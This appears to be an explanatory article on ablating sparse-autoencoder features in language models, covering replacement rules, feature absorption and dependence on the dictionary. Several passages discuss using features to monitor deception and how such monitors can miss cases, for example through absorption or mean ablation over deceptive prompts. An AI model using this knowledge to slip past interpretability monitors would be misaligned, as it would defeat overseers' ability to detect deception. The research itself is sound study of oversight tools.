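# Ablating dictionary features in language models: what it shows about causes and mechanisms

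## Dictionary features and what it means to ablate one

Feature ablation is a method for studying how a neural network produces its output. Researchers train a second network to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of learned patterns, called features, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as a city, a coding error or a mention of deceit. They then switch a feature off while the model processes a text, and compare the output with what the unmodified model produces. A change in the output is evidence that it depended on the feature.

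Feature ablation is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations and not only by its inputs and outputs. Ablation gives direct evidence about whether a behaviour depends on a feature. Finding out how the model computes the behaviour usually takes other kinds of evidence.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

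A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary as the possible next token. A fixed formula then converts the logits into probabilities. Many ablation experiments track the difference between two logits, such as those of "Sacramento" and "Albany". This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities.

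The dominant design is the transformer, a stack of layers that passes along one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe this running vector, the residual stream, as a shared channel between the layers. Each layer makes two additions to it:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

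In the attention step, several attention heads work in parallel to move information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) uses many small units called neurons to transform the vector at each position separately. Apart from some rescaling, the residual stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. An experimenter can therefore subtract one contribution and let the remaining layers run as usual. The vector that a layer produces at one token position is called an activation, written h from here on.

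### Why single neurons are hard to read

Interpreting a language model's activations one neuron at a time is difficult. Some neurons respond to one concept, but many others respond strongly to several that seem unrelated, a property known as polysemanticity. If a neuron is active on both legal prose and recipes, an observer can learn little from its activation, and switching it off disrupts the model's processing of both.

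The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A d-dimensional space can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold a great many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these directions to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. Each concept is then spread over many neurons, and a single neuron helps represent many concepts. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for every concept. There is even less reason to interpret single coordinates in the residual stream, because no operation there favors one axis over any other direction.

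### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts lie along directions, the task is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of them and rewrites each activation as

h = b + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ + e

Here b is a bias, a fixed vector that is the same for every input. Each feature j has a direction dⱼ of length one and a strength zⱼ, which is zero or positive and varies from token to token. The error term e is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Without e, the right-hand side is the reconstruction, ĥ. The strengths come from the SAE's encoder,

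zⱼ = max(0, wⱼ · h + cⱼ)

with learned weights wⱼ and a learned offset cⱼ. Training adjusts all these quantities over a large sample of activations to make the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

as small as possible. The squared distance rewards accurate reconstruction. The sum of strengths, weighted by a constant λ, penalises the use of many features at once, so that most strengths end up at exactly zero on any given token. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but a count gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. The fixed length of the directions matters too: without it, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and stretching every direction to match, with no gain in sparsity.

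SAE training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent. People, or another language model, name each feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it activates most strongly.

The penalty also causes shrinkage, which means it lowers the strengths of features that are clearly present. Some of each feature's contribution then ends up in e. Several newer SAE designs reduce shrinkage by separating the choice of which features are active from the estimate of their strengths.

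Neuroscientists used sparse dictionaries in the 1990s to decompose natural images. In 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team used them to recover readable features from a one-layer transformer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's mid-sized production model. They trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error term.

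These features differed from individual neurons. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), crowdworkers rated features from Pythia-70M, a small open model, as significantly easier to interpret than its neurons. Still, a feature is an entry in a dictionary that researchers trained, not a part of the model itself like an attention head. Barez and colleagues note that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features.

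### From readable features to ablation

Safety researchers want readable features because a behavioural test can reveal a dangerous capability, but passing the test does not prove that the capability is absent or that good behaviour will carry over to other situations. A feature that reliably stood for deception would give them something to monitor and perhaps something to switch off. Templeton and colleagues found features that respond to text about deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but warned against reading much into them, since representing lies is different from telling them. The texts that activate a feature also don't show whether it has a function, because a feature might respond consistently to something and have none. Ablation became the usual final check because it tests for a function directly, by changing the feature and measuring the output. Templeton and colleagues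 already treated its result as the "gold-standard causal effect" against which to judge quicker estimates.

There are two ways to carry it out. Both versions below set the feature's strength to zero, which is only one of the possible replacement values. The gentler one subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation and leaves everything else alone:

h_new = h − zⱼ dⱼ

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses this formula for sets of features, summing their contributions before subtracting. Templeton and colleagues describe splitting the activation into a reconstruction and an error term, changing one feature's strength in the reconstruction, and adding the error term back. Setting that strength to zero is equivalent to subtracting the feature's contribution.

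The alternative is to edit the list of strengths, decode it, and hand the model the result:

h_new = b + Σᵢ≠ⱼ zᵢ dᵢ = h − zⱼ dⱼ − e

Decoding directly from the edited features removes the error term along with the ablated feature. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which edits features in a vision model, rejects direct decoding as naive for this reason and instead moves the original activation along the feature's direction. In language models too, Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual-stream error terms severely disrupted their model.

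Keeping the error term also has a drawback. Anything about the concept that the SAE missed stays in the activation, where later layers can still use it, so a failure to find an effect is weaker evidence than it looks. Positive results don't have this problem. Marks and colleagues eliminated a model's ability to match verbs to subjects by ablating only a few features while leaving every error term in place, so the information in the error terms was not enough to preserve the behaviour. Getting the same effect by ablating neurons took hundreds of them in Pythia-70M and thousands in the larger Gemma-2-2B.

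The experimenter also has to decide where in the text to intervene. Templeton and colleagues ablated a feature at one token position at a time. When they steered the model, they held a feature at a chosen strength at every position to change what the model wrote. Ablating at a single position can miss a feature's effect if the feature's information is also available elsewhere in the sentence.

### A worked example in two dimensions

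Suppose an activation has just two numbers, h = (4.0, 3.0), and the model is choosing between "are" and "is". The SAE has three features for these two dimensions, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.8, 0.6). Feature 2 stands for a plural subject. On this token the strengths are 2.0, 2.5 and 0, and the bias is (0.2, 0.5). The reconstruction is then

(0.2, 0.5) + 2.0 × (1, 0) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.7, 2.5)

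and the error term is (0.3, 0.5). Let the later layers do nothing but multiply the first number by 0.2 and the second by 0.4, and add the results to get the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

| Activation passed to the later layers | Vector | Logit difference | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4.0, 3.0) | 2.00 | 88% |
| Feature 2 subtracted, error term kept | (2.5, 1.0) | 0.90 | 71% |
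| Reconstruction without feature 2 | (2.2, 0.5) | 0.64 | 65% |
| Full reconstruction, nothing ablated | (3.7, 2.5) | 1.74 | 85% |

Subtracting the feature lowers the logit difference by 1.10. Passing on the edited reconstruction lowers it by 1.36, and the extra 0.26 comes from losing the error term, which is unrelated to plural subjects. An experimenter who uses the edited reconstruction can correct for this by taking the full reconstruction as the baseline. The logit difference is 1.74 with the full reconstruction and 0.64 with the edited one, which again gives a drop of 1.10. The two methods agree exactly only because the later layers in this example are linear. In a real model those layers are nonlinear, so losing the error term can change how they respond to the feature.

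Ablation removes only the SAE's estimate of one feature's contribution, so part of the activation along that feature's direction can remain. In the example, the original activation extends 4.8 units along the direction of feature 2, and 2.3 units remain after the subtraction. Feature 1 supplies 1.2 of these because its direction overlaps with that of feature 2, the bias supplies 0.52, and the error term supplies 0.58. Ablating feature 3 changes nothing because its strength is already zero.

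### Necessity, sufficiency and mechanism

A feature is causally necessary for a behaviour on a given input if the behaviour would not have occurred without the feature. In the toy model, feature 2 contributes to the choice of "are" but is not necessary for it, because when the feature is removed, "are" becomes less likely but is still the most likely word. Barez and colleagues offer a graded measure of necessity: one minus the ratio of the average score after ablation to the average score before it. With the probability of "are" on this one input as the score, feature 2 gets about 0.19. This measure is more informative than a yes or no, though it depends on the choice of score.

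A feature is sufficient for a behaviour if setting it produces that behaviour in the conditions tested. When Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded strength, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. The conditions matter because the rest of the model was intact and still formed the sentences. Barez and colleagues also use a stricter test for groups of internal parts, in which the experimenter replaces the activations of everything *outside* the group and checks whether the behaviour survives.

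A feature can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. For example, if a model represents a concept in two redundant places, either may be enough to trigger the behaviour. A feature can also be necessary without being sufficient, when the behaviour depends on a dozen others as well.

A mechanism is the set of intermediate quantities, and the operations on them, by which the model turns its input into the behaviour. For example, in a sentence that begins "The girls that the teacher sees", the main verb must agree with "girls" and not with the nearer "teacher". Marks and colleagues found that some features detect the number of the main subject, others detect the boundaries of the relative clause and help carry the number to its end, and others raise the probability of the matching verb form. Ablating the plural features could establish that agreement depends on them, but would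 not show how the number gets past "teacher". Even the fuller account is partial, because the circuit they annotated for Pythia-70M, which had 86 nodes counting features and error terms, recovered about a fifth of the performance that the model loses when every node takes its average value.

### A ladder of claims

Several claims lie between noticing that a feature responds to a topic and explaining what the feature does, and researchers can easily treat evidence for one as evidence for the next. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) arranges these claims in order of strength. The paper is about attention heads, but the order also applies to features. An example from Templeton and colleagues can illustrate it. Claude 3 Sonnet completes the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" with "Sacramento".

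1. Correlation: a feature is active on texts about California.
2. Decodability: a simple classifier, trained on the model's activations, can recover from them which state the text concerns.
3. Intervention effect: ablating the California feature lowers the logit of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany".
4. Specific causal contribution: the drop is larger than for comparable features, and it affects this behaviour more than unrelated ones.
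5. Mechanistic role: the feature holds the state as an intermediate result, which earlier steps derive from the player and later steps use to find the capital.

The step from the second claim to the third calls for intervention, because an activation can contain information that no later layer uses. Decodability therefore doesn't guarantee an effect, and neither does correlation. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that features that look important by correlational standards often turn out to be only partly causal, and that the most selective features often don't have the largest effects. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) draws a similar distinction using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of association, intervention and counterfactual, and places ablation at the level of intervention.

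The Kobe Bryant example clearly supports the third claim. Templeton and colleagues ablated each active feature, and the California feature had one of the five largest effects, along with features for Bryant, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The example also gives some support to the fourth claim, because the California feature had little effect when the prompt instead asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, which is Boston. But this compares only two prompts, and Templeton and colleagues themselves call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

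The ablations do not establish the fifth claim here, even though the features fit a chain from player to team to city to state. All five features come from a single layer, where no feature can act on another, and the experiment measured only each feature's effect on the final answer. It therefore doesn't show whether the model derived the state from the team or had stored an association between Bryant and California.

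Huang is similarly careful about five attention heads in GPT-2 small. Removing them hurt performance on a copying task more than removing comparable heads did. This supports the claim that removing the heads affects copying, but the evidence that the effect was specific to copying did not hold up in a larger run. To explain what the heads compute, Huang would want further experiments, such as replacing their values with values from another input or analysing how their effect varies with the input.

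## Choosing which features to ablate

Templeton and colleagues could ablate every active feature in the Kobe Bryant example because they had only one short prompt. Researchers who study a behaviour over thousands of prompts need a shortlist, which they usually make by observation. They run the model on many ordinary texts, record how strongly each feature activates, and rank the features by how closely their activation varies with the behaviour. The measure can be a correlation, the difference between a feature's average activation with and without the behaviour, or the feature's weight in a simple classifier. The researchers then test the top features in ablation or steering experiments.

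This procedure selects features for their association with a behaviour and then relies on their influence over it, which association does not guarantee.

### Association and influence

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, work out how far association can stand in for influence. Let F(h) be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, as a function of the activations h at all token positions. Let Δ(h) be the change that an intervention makes to h. The first-order effect of the intervention is

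α = average over prompts of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

where the gradient ∇F(h) lists how fast the output changes as each number in h changes. In the two-number example of the previous section, the gradient of the logit difference is (0.2, 0.4) everywhere. Ablating the plural feature changes the activation by −2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.5, −2.0), so α is −0.3 − 0.8 = −1.10, which is exactly the measured drop. In a real model the gradient shifts on the way from the original activation to the edited one, so α is an approximation that gets worse as edits grow. It is cheap, though. One backward pass per prompt, the same calculation that training uses, provides the gradient for every feature at once.

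Guo and colleagues prove that observational scores do not, in general, determine α. For example, suppose that the first and second numbers of the activation are equal in every text a researcher has collected. A model that outputs the first number and a model that outputs the second give the same output on all of these texts, so every correlation, classifier and significance test gives the same result for both. But adding 1 to only the first number raises one model's output by 1 and leaves the other's unchanged. A third model could output the second number plus t times the difference between them (the first number minus the second). It also matches the other two on every collected text, but the same edit changes its output by t. Since t can be any number, positive or negative, the observations determine neither the size nor the sign of the effect.

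The general result covers any edit whose average change is not a combination of differences between observed activations. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of a typical edit lay outside the span of these differences. This was partly because they compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, at most eleven at a time, and eleven activations can differ from one another along at most ten independent directions. The proof also assumes that the researcher has only the observations. Someone with access to the model's weights can compute the gradient, which settles the question for the prompts being studied.

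More data would not make association a good measure of influence either. Guo and colleagues regress the output on how far the activation extends along a feature's direction at the final token, and use the slope of this linear probe to predict what an edit will do. The slope across prompts can differ from the model's response to a small change on any one prompt. Other parts of the activation also rise and fall with the feature, so the slope includes their influence, but the edit leaves them unchanged. Ablation has a further problem, because the feature may be strongest on the prompts where the model responds to it least. In four models with one SAE each, on tasks such as recalling capitals, naming a country's language and adding numbers, the median effect of moving along a feature's direction was 3 to 5% of what the slope predicted.

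Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Guo and colleagues ranked 39 features for this task using an observational importance statistic that corrects for correlations between features, then ablated two of them.

| Feature ablated | Rank among 39 | Size of the edit | Change predicted by the gradient | Measured change | Probability of "Turkish" |
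|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102779 | 1 | 97.0 | +0.012 | +0.015 | 35.3% |
| 99439 | 23 | 24.2 | +0.224 | +0.201 | 40.3% |

The changes are in standardised units of log-probability. Removing the top-ranked feature changed the activation four times as much as removing the lower-ranked one, but barely changed the log-probability of the answer. Removing the lower-ranked feature made "Turkish" more likely, so the model was giving this answer in spite of that feature. The example is only an illustration, because Guo and colleagues picked it afterwards using a rule that admitted only cases where selecting features by gradient had worked better.

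The broader evidence comes from tens of thousands of single-feature ablations. Among those that had any effect, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17 to 35%. The probe's rates are below chance because a prediction of no change counts as wrong, and this probe reads only the final token, where many of the features are never active. Among feature–task pairs for which both methods predicted a non-negligible change, the two agreed on the sign in 217 of 331, or about two thirds. This comparison is fairer to the probe, but the probe is still a poor basis for choosing what to ablate. Probes that averaged over all positions covered nearly all the features but still overstated their effects.

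Guo and colleagues also used each method to choose sets of up to ten features, then ablated those sets on prompts they had not used in the selection. This precaution matters whenever researchers select features by their effect. The sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. The gradient's advantage over the importance statistic from the Turkish example was less certain.

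The gradient can mispredict the effect of steering a feature strongly or ablating several features together. When Guo and colleagues steered features at five times their highest recorded strength, the prediction was off by more than half for most of the features that the importance statistic had selected. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment used ten times the highest recorded strength. For the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the gradient predicted that removing either of two ten-feature sets would make "Italian" more likely, but both removals made it less likely. It therefore makes sense to collect candidates by association, rank them by gradient, and confirm the best by ablating them. Even a large confirmed effect doesn't show why the feature matters, and Guo and colleagues don't include necessity, sufficiency or mechanism in their result.

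### When one feature is not the whole concept

Ranking by gradient helps only with features in the dictionary. Those features depend on the SAE's size and sparsity penalty, and their boundaries don't necessarily match those of any quantity the model uses.

One known mismatch is feature splitting, in which a concept has one feature in a small dictionary but several in a larger one. A feature for mathematics, for example, may be replaced by separate features for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting using the first letter of a word, which is unambiguous. In an SAE for the earliest layer of Gemma-2-2B, they found one feature for tokens that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a lower-case l. They do not treat such splits as necessarily a problem, since both features are easy to identify. Ablating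 only one of them will underestimate how much the model depends on the letter, but ablating both fixes this.

Feature absorption, which is harder to notice, arises when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies a word that starts with S. The training penalty grows with the sum of the feature strengths, so merging the two concepts into one feature lowers it. Suppose each concept adds one unit to the activation and their directions are at right angles. With a penalty weight of λ, two separate features incur a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions produces the same vector with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that includes the letter, and the general "starts with S" feature stays inactive on "short" even though the word starts with S.

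Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial concepts in a 50-dimensional space. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second concept occurred only together with the first, the first concept's feature became inactive whenever the second concept was present, and the second feature's direction came to include the first's direction. The other two features stayed correct.

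In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a layer-3 feature that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short", even though the model can name that word's first letter. A feature for variants of the word "short" is active there instead. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, to compare this feature's direction with that of a classifier trained to detect an initial S. The similarity was only 0.12, about a fifth of the letter feature's. But the "short" feature is about five times as strong, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. That effect disappeared when they removed the classifier's direction from the feature before ablating it, so it came from the part of the feature that lies along that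 direction.

Ablating the "starts with S" feature on the word "short" leaves the output exactly the same, because the feature's strength there is already zero. The model does use the letter here, but a researcher could easily conclude from this result that it doesn't. Ablating the "short" feature changes the output, but the researcher may attribute the change to the word's meaning.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts a case only if the letter's own features are completely inactive and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already moved information about the letter to the final token, so ablating anything at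 the original word has little effect.

A feature can be inactive where it should be active even when the concepts involved don't imply one another. Researchers often look for a concept in a dictionary by taking a direction they already know, for example from a classifier, and picking the feature whose direction is most similar. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested such matches in a toy network that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions. The network drops the 10 least important features and represents the other 22, so the correct answer is known for each. Bal counted a feature as recovered if the similarity to its match was at least 0.90, ignoring sign, and then ablated and steered every match. In a degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matches (77%) were never active when the feature was present, so ablating them had no effect. In a well-trained SAE, this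 was true of 2 of the 22.

Some inert matches were almost perfect in direction, with similarities up to 0.9998. This can happen because the match checks only a feature's direction (dⱼ), which an SAE keeps separate from the parameters that determine when the feature is active (wⱼ and cⱼ). In the degraded SAE, many matches were inactive because they were not among the fixed number of strongest features that the encoder keeps on each input. The inert matches that remain even with good training come from pairs of true features that point in opposite directions. One dictionary entry lies along the line of both, but its strength cannot be negative, so it is active for only one of them. Steering with such an entry still worked, even where ablating it had exactly zero effect.

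These percentages come from a toy model and don't estimate how often real dictionaries fail. The 77% also comes from an SAE in poor condition. Bal also checked 83 concepts against a public SAE for GPT-2 small. Only 7 had a match that met the threshold, and 1 of those matches was inert, but 7 is too small a sample to give a rate. It may be more worrying that a handful of features were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.

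So ablating a concept's supposed feature can leave the concept in the activation. It can remain in the other half of a split feature, in a more specific feature that has absorbed it, or in the error term. A null result from ablating one feature is therefore even weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. Researchers can ablate more features, adding them as long as each one improves a classifier for the concept, or choose features by their gradient effect on the output instead of their labels. They can also remove the classifier's direction from the whole activation without using the dictionary. But a wider ablation also removes more unrelated information. For example, ablating the "short" feature removes information about the rest of the word as well as its first letter.

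In safety work, absorption would matter most in a feature used to monitor something like deception. The feature could be active on most examples of deception but inactive on a particular kind that has its own feature. For this reason, Chanin and colleagues warn against relying on features as classifiers.

### How much depends on the dictionary

If SAE training recovers units the model already has, trained dictionaries should do much better than random ones, and separate training runs should produce the same features.

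Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained SAEs with versions whose training was restricted. Most of their tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. In the frozen-decoder version, every feature direction kept its random starting value, and training changed only the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. In the soft-frozen version, directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

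The test closest to ablation took a sentence about one city and replaced the strengths of selected features with those from a sentence about another. A good edit changes one fact and leaves the others alone. For example, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. Trained SAEs scored about 0.72 on this test, and soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.73. Random baselines also came close on how well a language model could describe the features, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs.

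The soft-frozen result is only limited evidence against trained SAEs, because a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach 0.6 with a learned direction. That is enough to single out a concept, since two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.02. The frozen decoder is the stricter baseline, and it scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs. Training helps, but random directions achieve most of the trained score, apparently because tens of thousands of them offer so many combinations to choose from. A successful edit with a well-chosen set of features is therefore poor evidence that the features are the model's own units.

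Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while the best design recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If real models are similar, rare concepts are the most likely to have no feature in the dictionary, so researchers would have none to shortlist for those concepts.

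Results also vary with how the SAE was trained. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the simplest features, those active on one vocabulary item and its variants. They compared three SAE families (sets of SAEs that share a training method). On ordinary web text, they subtracted each feature's contribution and recorded the logit of its token. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE family and layer, the logit fell more than it did for control features of similar strength.

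Cho and colleagues call this causal necessity, but it is weaker than necessity as defined above. It means that a logit falls on average, often by very little. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope SAEs, the average fall was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter.

The best evidence that the SAE family matters comes from Gemma-3-1B, where ablation had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with GemmaScope and 18 of 25 with BatchTopK. In Gemma-2-2B the two families hardly differed on this measure, with significant effects in 26 of 26 layers for GemmaScope and 24 of 25 for BatchTopK. When Cho and colleagues paired features for the same token across the two families, ablating the BatchTopK feature disturbed later layers more.

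In their abstract, Cho and colleagues make a stronger claim about a third family, LlamaScope, whose features seemed largely redundant. After an ablation, the token's rank at the same layer stayed within twice its earlier value for 96 to 98% of LlamaScope features, compared with 62 to 71% for most of the SAEs on Gemma models. The abstract describes this as a contrast on the same base model. But they ran LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the other families only on other models, so the difference may come from the models. The comparison within Gemma doesn't have this problem, but the cause of the difference there is unclear. Changing only the encoder's activation function moved the effect in the opposite direction, so possible explanations include the training data, the dictionary size and other training details.

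SAEs trained with an identical recipe still differ if they start from different random seeds. The low overlap mentioned earlier concerns what their features look like, but for ablation it matters whether removing them has the same effect. Li (2026) measured this directly in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, though in image encoders rather than language models. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 features from each, and matched each feature to the one with the most similar direction in each of the other four SAEs, using each feature only once. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

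For each pair, Li ablated one feature, separately ablated its match, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared distance between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first feature's change. A match that changed the output in the same direction but half as much would just pass, so the test is not especially strict. The pass rates were 12%, 41% and 70%. The 12% was for a middle layer of the encoder DINOv2, where each SAE had about 550 active features per position. The 70% was for a late layer with a smaller dictionary and about 76 active features per position.

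Two features can point in the same direction and still fail the matching test because they are active on different parts of an image. At the middle layer, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely similar directions and encoder weights failed. Li also checked whether splitting could explain the failures by replacing the first feature with the best weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE. At most 11 of the weakly matched pairs passed with this replacement in any setting, so in most of these cases no combination of the second SAE's features was a good substitute.

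Chance does not explain the matches that pass. When Li paired trained features with features from an SAE with random directions, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. Shuffling the matches among trained features gave no passes either. These results are compatible with the good scores of random dictionaries, because Korznikov and colleagues tested whether some selection of features can do a job, while Li tested whether one particular feature reappears. Depending on the setting, between 50 and 368 of the 640 sampled features recurred with their effects intact, passing with their matches in all four other SAEs.

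### Useful without being unique

A defender of SAEs can reply that a dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not rejecting SAEs. Chanin and colleagues say of the two L features that whether one feature or a pair is more useful depends on the context.

The reply is right about the effects of particular edits. If a second SAE in the two-number example had a plural feature with direction (0.8, 0.6) and the same strength, 2.5, ablating it would change the activation by (−2.0, −1.5) and lower the logit difference by 1.00. Ablating the original feature lowered it by 1.10. Both results are facts about the model, because the later layers receive only a vector and respond to it in the same way whatever dictionary it came from. But neither number is the single correct measure of how much the model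 depends on plurality.

Given this reply, researchers can still claim that a given ablation changes a given output by a given amount. They can also claim that a feature works for a practical use, such as steering or monitoring, if someone has tested that use on new inputs. These tests apply to the SAE that produced the feature, and Cho and colleagues advise repeating the ablation after switching to another SAE family.

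Ablating a feature only partly supports the claim that a behaviour depends on a concept, such as plurality or deception. The claim also requires the feature's label to be correct, which is a separate problem, and it becomes more credible if features for the same concept in other dictionaries have similar effects. Checking this can take fairly little compute. In Li's image encoders, comparing what two matched features add to the activation at the edited layer predicted whether ablating them would have similar effects, with errors on at most 1.3% of pairs in the first round of tests. This comparison requires training a second SAE but not running the later layers.

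The reply does not extend to claims about the model's own parts, such as that it has exactly one feature for deception, or that a chain of features is the series of steps it computes. Those claims depend on whether another dictionary would divide the activation differently. The reply also does not support claims of absence. If a deception feature is inactive, or ablating it changes nothing, the model may still represent deception in a feature that combines it with something else, or in a direction that the dictionary never learned.

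## What value replaces the removed feature

So far, ablating a feature has meant setting its strength to zero. Experimenters can also use other replacement values, and the measured effect can depend as much on the value chosen as on the feature. Li chose ablation for comparing SAE seeds because it "has no strength to tune", which is true once the experimenter has settled on zero. Other values can leave part of the feature in place or add some of it to inputs where it was inactive.

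### Four replacement rules

Replacing the strength of feature j with a value r changes the activation to

h_new = h + (r − zⱼ) dⱼ

The error term and all other features stay unchanged. Setting r = 0 gives the subtraction used in the earlier sections. The four common rules differ only in r.

| Rule | Replacement strength r | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What would the model do if the feature were absent? |
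| Mean | The average of zⱼ over a dataset D | How much depends on the feature's departure from its average level in D? |
| Resample | The value of zⱼ on another input, drawn at random from D | How much does it matter that the strength comes from this input and not another one in D? |
| Optimal | The constant a that minimises the average over D of L(output with zⱼ = a, original output) | How well could the model do on D if the strength carried no information about the input? |

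The last rule comes from Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). L measures how far the ablated model's output is from the original output. For language models, they use the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. No formula gives the best constant, so they search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

Under all four rules, r is independent of the current input. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter instead takes the value from a chosen second input, usually one that resembles the current input, so the value can still carry information about it.

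Zero is harder to justify as a replacement value for components than for features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary for a component and not inherently neutral. An attention head may write to the residual stream on nearly every token, and training has adjusted the later layers to that output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

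Most SAE features, by contrast, are inactive on most tokens, so later layers usually receive zero from them. Setting a feature to zero also fits the definition of causal necessity, because it makes the feature absent. The exceptions are features that are active on almost every token, for which zero is as unusual as it is for an attention head.

### A worked example

Suppose a feature's strength z is 0 on half the inputs in a dataset and 4 on the other half, and the next layer computes max(0, z − 1). The output is 0 on the first half and 3 on the second. The table shows the effect of each rule on an input where z was 4, and the average squared error over the whole dataset.

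| Rule | Replacement | New output | Fall in output | Squared error over the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Mean | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Resample | 0 or 4, equally likely | 0 or 3 | 1.5 on average | 4.5 |
| Optimal | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The optimal constant here minimises squared error. The original outputs are 0 and 3, so the best single output is 1.5, which the layer produces when z is 2.5. Li and Janson note that the mean of z would be the best constant if the layer were linear. Here the threshold at 1 makes the best constant higher than the mean.

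Resampling and optimal ablation lower the output by the same amount on average, but their effects on individual inputs differ. A resampled value either leaves the output at 3 or lowers it to 0, so resampling's squared error is twice that of optimal ablation.

Where the feature was inactive, zero ablation changes nothing, but mean ablation raises the output from 0 to 1, optimal ablation raises it to 1.5, and resampling raises it to 3 half the time. For the last three methods, the average effect over the whole dataset therefore mixes the effect of removing the feature with the effect of adding it where it was absent.

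### A mean needs a dataset

The mean in this example is 2 only because half the inputs activate the feature. If 1 input in 100 did, the mean would be 0.04, which is below the threshold, and mean ablation would lower the output by 3, just as zero ablation does. If the dataset contained only inputs where the strength is 4, the mean would also be 4 and mean ablation would change nothing. So for the same model, feature and input, mean ablation can lower the output by 3, 2 or 0, depending on the dataset. Resampling and optimal ablation also give 0 in the last case, because the only value in the dataset is 4.

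Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across the dataset and preserve information that is constant. A rare SAE feature has a mean close to zero over general web text, so mean ablation there is nearly the same as zero ablation. Over prompts written to elicit one behaviour, the feature may be active every time, and mean ablation then leaves most of it in place. A researcher who averaged a deception feature over deceptive prompts alone could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

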